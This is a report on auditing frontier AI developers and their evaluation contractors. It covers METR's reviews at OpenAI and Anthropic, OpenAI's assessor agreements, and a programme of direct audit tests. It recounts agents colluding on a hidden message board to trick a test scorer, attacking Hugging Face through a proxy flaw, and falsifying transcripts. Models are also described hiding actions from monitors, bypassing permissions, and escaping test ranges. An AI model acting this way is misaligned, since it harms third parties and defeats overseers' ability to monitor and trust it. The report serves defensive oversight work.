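An auditor who only read descriptions of the controls would probably have missed these weaknesses, because such documents describe how monitoring is supposed to work. The auditor would also have missed a gap in coverage. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers estimated the system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger.

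Suppose OpenAI had described its control as "staff investigate every alert about an internal agent". An auditor could have sampled 25 alerts, found that staff had properly investigated each one, and reported no exceptions. But the sample could not have revealed the gap, because traffic outside the monitoring system produces no alerts. To find the gap, someone had to start with all the traffic and work out how much of it the monitors covered.

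METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR says one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two outsiders found flaws within weeks, which suggests that the developers' own staff had not found all the easy ones. Two exercises are too few to show how common such flaws are.

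OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations. They said the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report.

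Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But a customer who receives a Type 2 SOC 2 report can see every test the auditor performed and its result. Outsiders learned less than that about the pilot's testing, even though it went much deeper than an ordinary SOC 2 examination.

The findings also apply only to an old version of the system. The researchers tested it as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

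### Forensic work on the Hugging Face records

In METR's review after the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to reconstruct from records what OpenAI's agents had done and why. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI.

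According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board. From these records, they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used the board to help each other cheat on a hacking test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

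Outside reviewers could also gather evidence about agents' motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) found that the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This finding can help a developer decide which systems to protect, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted.

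The reviewers could not establish which of OpenAI's controls had failed. Their agreement limited the review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the subjects an auditor of controls would have started with: the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers concentrated on the final week. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI picked 26 June as the date a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository, but the reviewers' terms did not allow them to check whether it had happened earlier. According to noze, no outsider has verified OpenAI's 51-page account of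 the later phase.

Even within those dates, some of the communication about the attack never reached the reviewers' datasets, and agents had falsified some of the entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the falsifications the team saw were all small, easily noticed trials, and that the team saw no successful edits to the original transcripts. The damage to this review was therefore probably minor.

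An auditor of AI testing must check not only that records are complete and accurate, but also whether the model under test could alter them. A log stored where the model cannot write to it would be much better evidence than one kept inside the test environment.

The reviewers had six days to examine over a thousand long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had lied or misled them in some of its analysis. By their own description, their main analyst had weak competence and doubtful objectivity, the two qualities an auditor must check before using someone else's work. More time and a model from another developer would have reduced both problems.

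OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, but readers had some protection because the report opens with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the statement.

METR had worked under stricter terms in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It accessed the model through an API (a connection for sending requests from outside) and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published. In the four months to October, METR reported on OpenAI under three sets of publication rules, so readers have to check which set applied to judge how much an omission matters.

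### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of a larger programme of embedded assessments. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of the assessors, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. The others are Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

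| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; researchers selected by OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
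| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful attempts) | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts, and monitoring records | Public reporting expected |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents; approved researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
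| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
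- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims like these help an auditor because evidence can contradict them. The third is especially ambitious because Apollo would have to search records of internal use that are as complete as possible to support it. If those records came only from the monitored part of OpenAI's agent traffic, Apollo would miss any attempt made elsewhere.

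OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides what the agreement calls a "formal attestation". Auditors would call this a management assertion, because it comes from the company under review. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

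METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would be broader than the summer pilot, but they have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks inside the developer and hopes to return for about eight more in early 2027, with wider access and information on how test results affect release decisions. The second visit would address a gap in earlier outside testing, because a firm that only measures a model cannot tell whether anyone acted on the results.

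Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to debug training runs, so Goodfire could later assess changes it had suggested. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor needs to disclose a client's recent attempt to buy it, even if it values its independence, as Goodfire's refusal may indicate.

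OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of that. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which staff the team talks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

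Vetting reviewers who will see unreleased models is a normal security measure. Letting the developer choose which employees they interview is harder to defend, because it may leave out an engineer who knows about a problem.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Altman described. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

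Most outside firms will not get those terms from Anthropic. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Developers fear that such details would reach competitors, but a model's design can determine how well anyone can monitor it.

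### The dismissal of three researchers

The risks of talking to outsiders about model design became a public issue around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review, and another of the three had worked on the investigation.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with the outside researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

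In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

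The researchers dispute this. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

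Nobody outside can settle the dispute without knowing what the messages contained. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it has not published evidence that the researchers disclosed them.

Whichever account is right, the effect on the remaining staff matters to a reviewer. The three researchers say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, engineers may give an outside assessor only brief, safe answers, and interviews will reveal less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff written rules on what they may share with a named assessor. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architecture. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews, which would help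 staff who do not want to speak in front of a manager.

### Where these reviews fall on the assurance scale

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues provide a way to compare the reviews. The four levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification:

- **AAL-1:** Auditors spend a limited time mainly on one system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can report on that system's properties but cannot rule out that the company omitted something important.
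- **AAL-2:** Auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the organisation. They should be able to catch claims that internal records contradict.
- **AAL-3:** Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover the company's systems and decision-making more fully. They still cannot exclude deliberate deception on matters that would change their conclusions.
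- **AAL-4:** Auditors verify the company continuously, with methods that can rule out such deception.

The paper's listed authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so three of OpenAI's four assessors contributed to its scale. The paper appeared in January 2026, before any of the reviews described here, and placing those reviews on the scale requires some judgment.

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1, since METR accessed the model from outside and got some of its information from a questionnaire. The Hugging Face review had much better records, but OpenAI chose the period under review and excluded most questions about its own conduct, so this was not a company-wide assessment either. The summer pilot's access was closer to AAL-2, since two people read internal code, but the pilot covered only monitoring.

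Of these arrangements, METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. Apollo's four-month review inside OpenAI may come closer, because Apollo will compare evidence from training, testing and internal use. In each case the developer controls some of what the reviewers see, so none of these reviews could rule out deception.

Covering different subjects also does not make OpenAI's four agreements an AAL-2 audit. Someone would have to examine how the reviews relate to each other, including whether a failure that Transluce finds in a test affects Apollo's conclusion that models behave well. Brundage and colleagues also recommend stating the conditions under which a finding remains valid and withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold. For the pilot, OpenAI's expansion of the monitoring system would have been a reason to retest.

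### Checking compliance with a safety framework

According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessors will do what he considers an evaluator's primary job, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, if OpenAI skipped a test that its safety framework had promised before a release, Apollo could find no sign of subversion in the model and never learn about the skipped test.

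In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose reviews in which an independent party assesses whether a developer complies with its safety framework. They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of six decisions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose publicly, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the review takes place.

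A developer can decide separately how much to let a reviewer see and how much to publish. It could let a reviewer inspect internal systems but publish only a short summary, or publish a full report based on a few documents. The second option looks more open but provides weaker evidence. Timing is equally important, because a review after release can reveal a skipped test but comes too late to stop the release.

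Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to encourage compliance and give staff, regulators and the public more confidence. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including security risks, expense and damage to a company's reputation, and suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries. Reputational damage is hard to treat purely as a drawback, because a review that could never embarrass the developer would give it little reason to comply.

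An accountant could contribute more to this kind of review than to a search for misalignment, because the developer's framework supplies criteria to check against. If the framework requires a named executive to approve each release after reading the test results, an accountant knows how to check the approvals and their dates. Judging whether the executive understood a result on deceptive behaviour would still take someone with Apollo's or METR's expertise. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit that includes comparing a developer's practice with its framework, so a developer could use a voluntary review in 2027 to find out where its records are inadequate.

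### Do the reviews reach contractors?

The reviews at OpenAI have concentrated on its own systems. The summer pilot tested internal monitoring, and the Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI says the first assessments under the November agreements focus on models during training and internal use. The reported access covers OpenAI's models, records and staff, and includes no right to enter a contractor's test range or inspect its firewall.

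A review confined to the developer leaves out its outside testing partners, a known source of failures. OpenAI disclosed in August that two such partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. One partner, Irregular, had machines with an open internet connection that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic knew about. An assessor at OpenAI could have interviewed all of its safety staff about those tests without learning of the connection.

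Reviewers may still find a contractor's mistake in the developer's records. Anthropic found its earliest incident at Irregular in its own transcripts, while collecting them for METR. If a prompt includes a statement that the model has no internet access, but the transcript contains a reply from a public website, a reviewer can see the conflict without leaving the developer's office.

Apollo's second claim, about red-teaming, could also lead it to examine contractors' work if OpenAI supports that claim with outside red-teamers' results. Apollo would then have reason to ask how those firms ran their tests and which version of the model they used. Transluce might ask similar questions if any of the alignment tests it examines come from outside firms.

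Transcripts cannot show that an evaluator's test range was sealed, because the model may never have tried an open route out. To check this, the reviewer needs access to the range while it is still running. The developer could require this access in its contract with the evaluator and schedule the inspection before the test. An evaluator with several clients would reasonably want a say in who the reviewer is, because the reviewer might see another developer's unreleased model.

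Embedded reviewers also belong to outside organisations with their own security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. OpenAI requires reviewers to use its devices on its premises, which limits what a breach at METR could expose and reduces the developer's need for a SOC 2 report on METR's computers. A developer doesn't have this protection when a contractor runs an unreleased model on the contractor's own machines.

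## The tests an auditor must perform directly

An auditor has to directly test a contractor's containment and several other things that developers and contractors usually support with documents. The programme below is for a developer that hires one firm to measure a model's hacking ability and another to measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Six claims to test

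| Claim | Evidence usually offered | Direct test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: the model could reach only approved systems | Network diagram, questionnaire, SOC 2 report | Try to reach an outside server from every machine in the range | Any unapproved route, even if the model never used it |
| Identity: the firm tested the released model, with the stated safeguards on or off | Model name and date in the report | Compare the tested and released files, and send prompts that reveal which safeguards are on | An unexplained difference |
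| Completeness: the list includes every run | The contractor's own list | Match the contractor's logs with the developer's, in both directions | A run that appears in only one set of records, with no explanation |
| Grading: the scores reflect what the model did | Final scores, a signed review | Have an expert rescore a random sample without seeing the original scores | More disagreements than the agreed limit, or an error that moves the result across a danger threshold |
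| Strength: the tests could have found the danger | Description of the method, hours worked | Rerun some tests and plant known faults | A much higher score on the rerun, or too many missed faults |
| Follow-up: the developer acted on the findings | Closed tickets, a statement that it fixed the problem | Repeat the original attack, with variations, on the released product | The attack still works and nobody with authority accepted the risk before release |

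The auditor should set the limits before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer could argue that an open connection was harmless because the model never used it, or that nine wrong scores out of 60 were acceptable.

### Containment and identity

To test containment, the auditor needs a written list of the outside addresses, if any, that the model may contact. The auditor then sets up a server on the public internet and tries to reach it from inside the range. Because Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found in the exercise, the auditor should try from every machine, with every password and key in the scenario, and through every service the machines use.

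Services that fetch material from outside need the closest attention. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a flaw in a package-registry proxy, a server that downloads software for other machines, according to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication. The auditor can ask the evaluator to remove any such services that the test doesn't need, then have a specialist attack those that remain.

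The tester should also look up the fictional names in each scenario. A thorough search could have revealed the shared name in the Opus 4.7 case, but it would have found nothing in the Mythos 5 scenario. According to Anthropic, the made-up company's instructions told new developers to install a package that did not exist in the real public software library, so the model published a malicious one under that name. The tester therefore also has to check whether a model could register an unused name.

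The result of a probe is valid only until someone changes the settings. To detect changes, the evaluator can record a *hash* of the firewall rules at the time of the probe and at the start and end of each run. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If either hash from a run differs from the one recorded at the probe, the auditor cannot rely on the probe for that run. An automatic log of changes would also catch a rule that an engineer loosened and then restored between hashes.

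A biological test may consist only of questions and answers, with no network for the model to attack. Containment then mainly means restricting access to the transcripts, which may include hazardous information. The auditor can try to open them from an account that should not have access.

The auditor can also use hashes to check which model the evaluator tested. If the evaluator has its own copy of the model, the auditor can compare that file's hash with the released model's. If the developer hosts the model, the auditor needs the developer's deployment records to find out which file was in use during the evaluator's tests. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors should verify that model files are signed and version-controlled. Signatures and version control make both checks easier.

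Test results can still be useful if the model changes after testing. The developer can explain the change and repeat the most important tests on the final version. If it does neither, the auditor should report that the outside firm tested a different model.

"Safeguards off" can also describe more than one configuration. In the runs that led to the Irregular incidents, Claude lacked the filters and monitoring that accompany a public release, but Anthropic reports that it still had its safety training. A helpful-only model would have lacked that training too. The difference matters in biology, because an evaluator could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. To check, the auditor can send two sets of prompts through the evaluator's connection, one that the filters should block and one that a safety-trained model should refuse. The responses should match the configuration named in the report.

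### Completeness and grading

To check that a list of runs is complete, an auditor needs records that whoever wrote the list does not control. If the developer hosts the model, the auditor can use the developer's log of requests. If the contractor ran a copy elsewhere, the auditor can use the job scheduler's logs and the cloud provider's invoices. For example, if the invoices cover 1,900 hours of computing and the listed runs account for 1,400, the auditor should ask how the other 500 were used.

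The auditor has to check the logs against the list to find any runs that the contractor left out, and then check the list against the logs to find any that never took place.

The auditor also needs to test the logs. During a run, a tester can send a few harmless, marked requests from inside the range and then check every log that should contain them. If a request is missing, the log is incomplete. This check is becoming more important as models get better at hiding what they do. In October 2026, METR recommended treating the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times, the summer pilot at OpenAI found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

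The first step in checking a cyber test's grading is to confirm that the test can be passed. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation for a UK government toolkit, describes how to run a known solution through the scoring system. Anything below a perfect score suggests a misconfiguration. A change to Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, once made many tests impossible to solve. Without this check, an evaluator could have concluded that a model lacked a skill when the test was broken.

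An expert should then rescore a random sample of transcripts, including both passes and failures, without seeing the original scores. A model can look more capable than it is if it passes by exploiting a shortcut, as in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, or safer than it is if it fails because a tool crashed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses that evaluators should search for cheating by AI agents.

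Suppose the expert rescores 60 transcripts and disagrees with six of the original scores. The estimated error rate is 10%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close the result is to a danger threshold. Some disagreement is normal in biology because specialists can honestly differ on how useful an answer would be to a novice. The auditor should therefore first have two independent experts score some of the same transcripts to learn how much disagreement to expect.

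### Reruns, planted faults and retests

Repeating every test would be expensive, so the auditor has to choose which ones to repeat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The team repeating a test needs almost the same model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, because small differences in wording or settings can change the result.

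An AI model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a task half the time, it could easily succeed in six of ten attempts one day and four of ten the next. The second team should make enough attempts to distinguish this variation from an error by the first team. It should also repeat some tests with a larger computing budget, because a score that keeps rising shows that the first result was below the model's limit.

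The auditor can plant faults to measure how well the testers search. For a biological red team, the auditor could choose weaknesses for the developer to build into a version of the model, and keep them secret from the red team. The model might, for instance, reveal information about a harmless stand-in topic when a request is split across several messages. For a cyber range, the auditor could open a route that leads only to the auditor's own server and see whether an alert goes off. The auditor could also leave a shortcut in a task and see whether the graders notice a model using it.

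If the red team finds 15 of 20 planted weaknesses, its estimated detection rate is 75%, and the plausible range is about 51% to 91%. Even if it finds all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86%. These figures apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones, so if the auditor plants easy ones, a high detection rate is little evidence that the red team would find harder ones.

Past incidents are a good source of more realistic faults. Anthropic replayed its own incidents through different safeguards and found that the filter on Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, while the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. An auditor could replay incidents through a contractor's monitoring in the same way, using transcripts the contractor hasn't seen.

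When a developer reports that it has fixed a weakness, the auditor should repeat the original attack and then try variations. Suppose a red team got dangerous instructions from a model by asking in French, and the developer then blocked that exact prompt. The original attack would fail, but a slightly different French prompt, or the same one in Portuguese, might still work. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that developers retest repaired models, including under adversarial conditions where applicable.

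In the pilot at OpenAI, researchers found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A retest would need to cover both that route and other routes to the same permissions.

The auditor should also trace each serious finding to a decision and compare the date of that decision with the release date. A developer may accept a risk instead of fixing it, but someone with the authority to accept it should have done so before the release.

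### What a sample of runs can show

Suppose an auditor inspects *n* randomly chosen runs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 runs, the bound is about 11%, and for 60 runs it is about 5%. Sixty runs with no observed failures are still compatible with a failure in one run in 20. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor would notice only 80% of them, the bound for 60 runs rises to about 6%.

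For containment, it is more useful to ask how likely the sample is to include a bad run at all. If *K* of *N* runs are bad, each bad run has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Anthropic's first search found six runs with a breach among 141,006. The last column of the table uses those figures.

| Runs sampled | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fail | Chance of including at least one of the six |
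|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 12% |

For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to solve the formula for *n*:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

The answer is about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. At an hour per transcript, reading them would take one person about 30 years.

These numbers do not give a failure rate for cyber tests in general. As BTW Media points out, the 141,006 runs differed in model, configuration and date. The six runs are only those in which a model broke into a real system, and the connection may have been open in many others where the model never used it.

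It is better to test the environments than to sample runs, because an open environment is faulty all the time, while a run reveals the fault only if the model finds the connection and uses it. Suppose the 141,006 runs had used 200 environments, three of which had an open connection. Probing all 200 would find all three if the probe was good enough. A random sample of 60 environments would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the three, compared with 0.26% for a sample of 60 runs.

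A probe cannot test an environment that the evaluator has since changed or deleted. For past runs, the auditor should search every transcript and network log automatically for signs such as public web addresses, then have people examine the matches. If a search has an independent 90% chance of detecting each bad run, it is almost certain to find at least one of six but has only a 53% chance of finding all six. Misses may not be independent, as when Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of runs before starting the search.

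Random samples are still useful for problems that occur often, such as missing approvals and grading errors. If a tenth of the scores are wrong, a sample of 60 will almost certainly include at least one wrong score.

### Accountants, specialists and responsibility

An accountant can do most of the work on completeness, which involves obtaining logs from their source, matching them and asking about gaps. Accountants can also select random samples, compare hashes, and check who approved a release and when. IT auditors could run the basic connection test.

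Other tests need specialists. A penetration tester should attack the proxies and other approved routes out of a range. Someone experienced in AI evaluation should check the transcripts for shortcuts, and a biologist should judge whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who replicate tests need expertise in the risk and technical skill with AI systems.

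Responsibility for a specialist's work depends on who hires the specialist and who signs the conclusion:

- If an accountant hires a biologist to support an opinion, the accountant answers for the whole opinion.
- If the biologist signs a separate report, the biologist answers for that report, and the accountant's opinion should cover only the controls.
- If the developer hired the biologist, the work is part of the developer's evidence, and the accountant has to test it before relying on it.

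Alternatively, an accountant could use agreed-upon procedures to report only that a biologist with specified qualifications rescored 60 transcripts and disagreed with six scores.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms without enough expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A consortium should name the member responsible for the overall conclusion. Otherwise, the cybersecurity firm could vouch for the cyber range and the biologists for their questions, while nobody checks that both tested the same model.

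### Why a sound process is not enough

A red team can follow its plan perfectly and still miss the most dangerous weakness. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that attackers may discover the worst methods only after release. An auditor cannot tell from records of a team's qualifications and hours whether another team would have found something worse.

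Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not warn it that its models were as severely misaligned as the 2026 incidents revealed. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. An auditor could have confirmed that every planned test took place and still missed this gap, because nobody had planned such an exercise.

Anthropic has since added such a test, but its results are hard to interpret. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The newer models might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside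 the test.

An auditor can rerun this test and confirm the 30%, but an accurate score does not establish how often a model would cause harm in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar examples, such as a hacking exercise that measures puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack real systems, or a biology test that measures general knowledge of microbiology. Experts can spot some of these problems by reviewing the method, but an auditor also needs to rerun the test to catch errors that appear only when it runs.

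Two teams working independently can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one team finds *A* weaknesses, the other finds *B*, and *C* appear on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / C.

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15, and the teams have found 14 of them. If they have only 3 in common, the estimate rises to 40, and 21 of those remain undiscovered. This method assumes every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate is usually too low. A small overlap is still a strong reason to continue testing.

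Even experts with good access may not reach a firm conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its reviewers saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, so a set of planted faults that challenged testers last year may be too easy for this year's models and tools.

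An honest report on a red team would describe the testers' qualifications, time and access, the share of planted faults they found, and how much their findings overlapped with those of any second team. It should not conclude that no serious weakness remains.

### What the contract has to allow

An auditor cannot do most of these tests without the contractor's permission, so the developer should get that permission before the work begins. Ordinary technology contracts may be poor templates for this. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific terms are rare in a set of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Most contracts for safety testing are private, and they may be better templates.

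The contract should give the developer's auditor the right to probe the live range, obtain original logs and interview the engineers who built the range. It should also require the contractor to include these rights in its agreements with suppliers. A large cloud host will probably refuse to let one customer's auditor inspect its buildings, but the contractor can still provide the settings and logs of its cloud account. The confidentiality clause needs an exception for the auditor. According to Anthropic, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report what they find, so contracts with auditors should specify both.

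SC Media's commentary proposes a dated record of each run that lists the environment's version, network policy, permitted targets, model and safeguards. The record would also state whether the contractor shared infrastructure between clients and what evidence the contractor kept. A promise that "the environment is isolated" can't replace this record, because the record is most useful when the promise turns out to be false.

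**Retention.** Anthropic discovered a January incident in August, so a contractor that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs of it left to examine. An annual audit might not reach a January test until the following winter. Keeping logs and configurations for at least 18 months would cover that delay, and a developer might want to keep them longer for tests of its most capable models. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) recommends that customers negotiate access to logs, test results and configuration records for when they leave an AI supplier, but an auditor needs the same material while the relationship is still active.

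**Tracing past runs.** If the contractor finds a serious fault, the developer should have the right to ask which earlier runs used the affected configuration. SC Media's commentary warns that this can be hard to work out later, because logs expire and the people who run the tests may not maintain the software. A right to an answer within a fixed time gives the contractor a reason to keep the necessary records from the start.

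**Prompt notice of faults.** Many contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own project. The SC Media commentary argues that the duty should also apply when the contractor finds a serious fault in shared infrastructure during another client's test. For example, according to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident arose from the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The contract can limit this duty to serious faults in systems that the client's runs used, so that clients aren't warned about every minor bug. A useful notice would identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside connections, and what the contractor has not yet checked.

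These terms would burden a small evaluator, which might have to host several developers' auditors each year. Developers could reduce the work by agreeing on a common form for the run records and accepting one shared probe of any environment they all use.

### Security, secrecy, delay and scarce experts

Each additional tester with access to an unreleased model or hazardous biological transcripts gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed attacks that included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's equipment, as OpenAI requires. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team.

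Planting faults is risky because a weakened model could leak and an opened route could lead somewhere the auditor did not intend. The auditor should use harmless stand-in topics, supervise the run, and confirm afterwards that no planted fault remains.

Secrecy reduces what the public can learn from the tests. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and indicate which ones the redactions affected, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. The same could happen with an audit of a biological red team.

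Direct tests also take time, and SecureBio had only four days to assess Astra. To limit the delay, the auditor can probe the range and check the model's identity before the test starts, then match logs while it runs. The auditor should finish rescoring and the most important reruns before the developer decides whether to release the model. Less urgent reruns can wait, provided the developer is willing to restrict or withdraw the model if the results reveal a serious problem.

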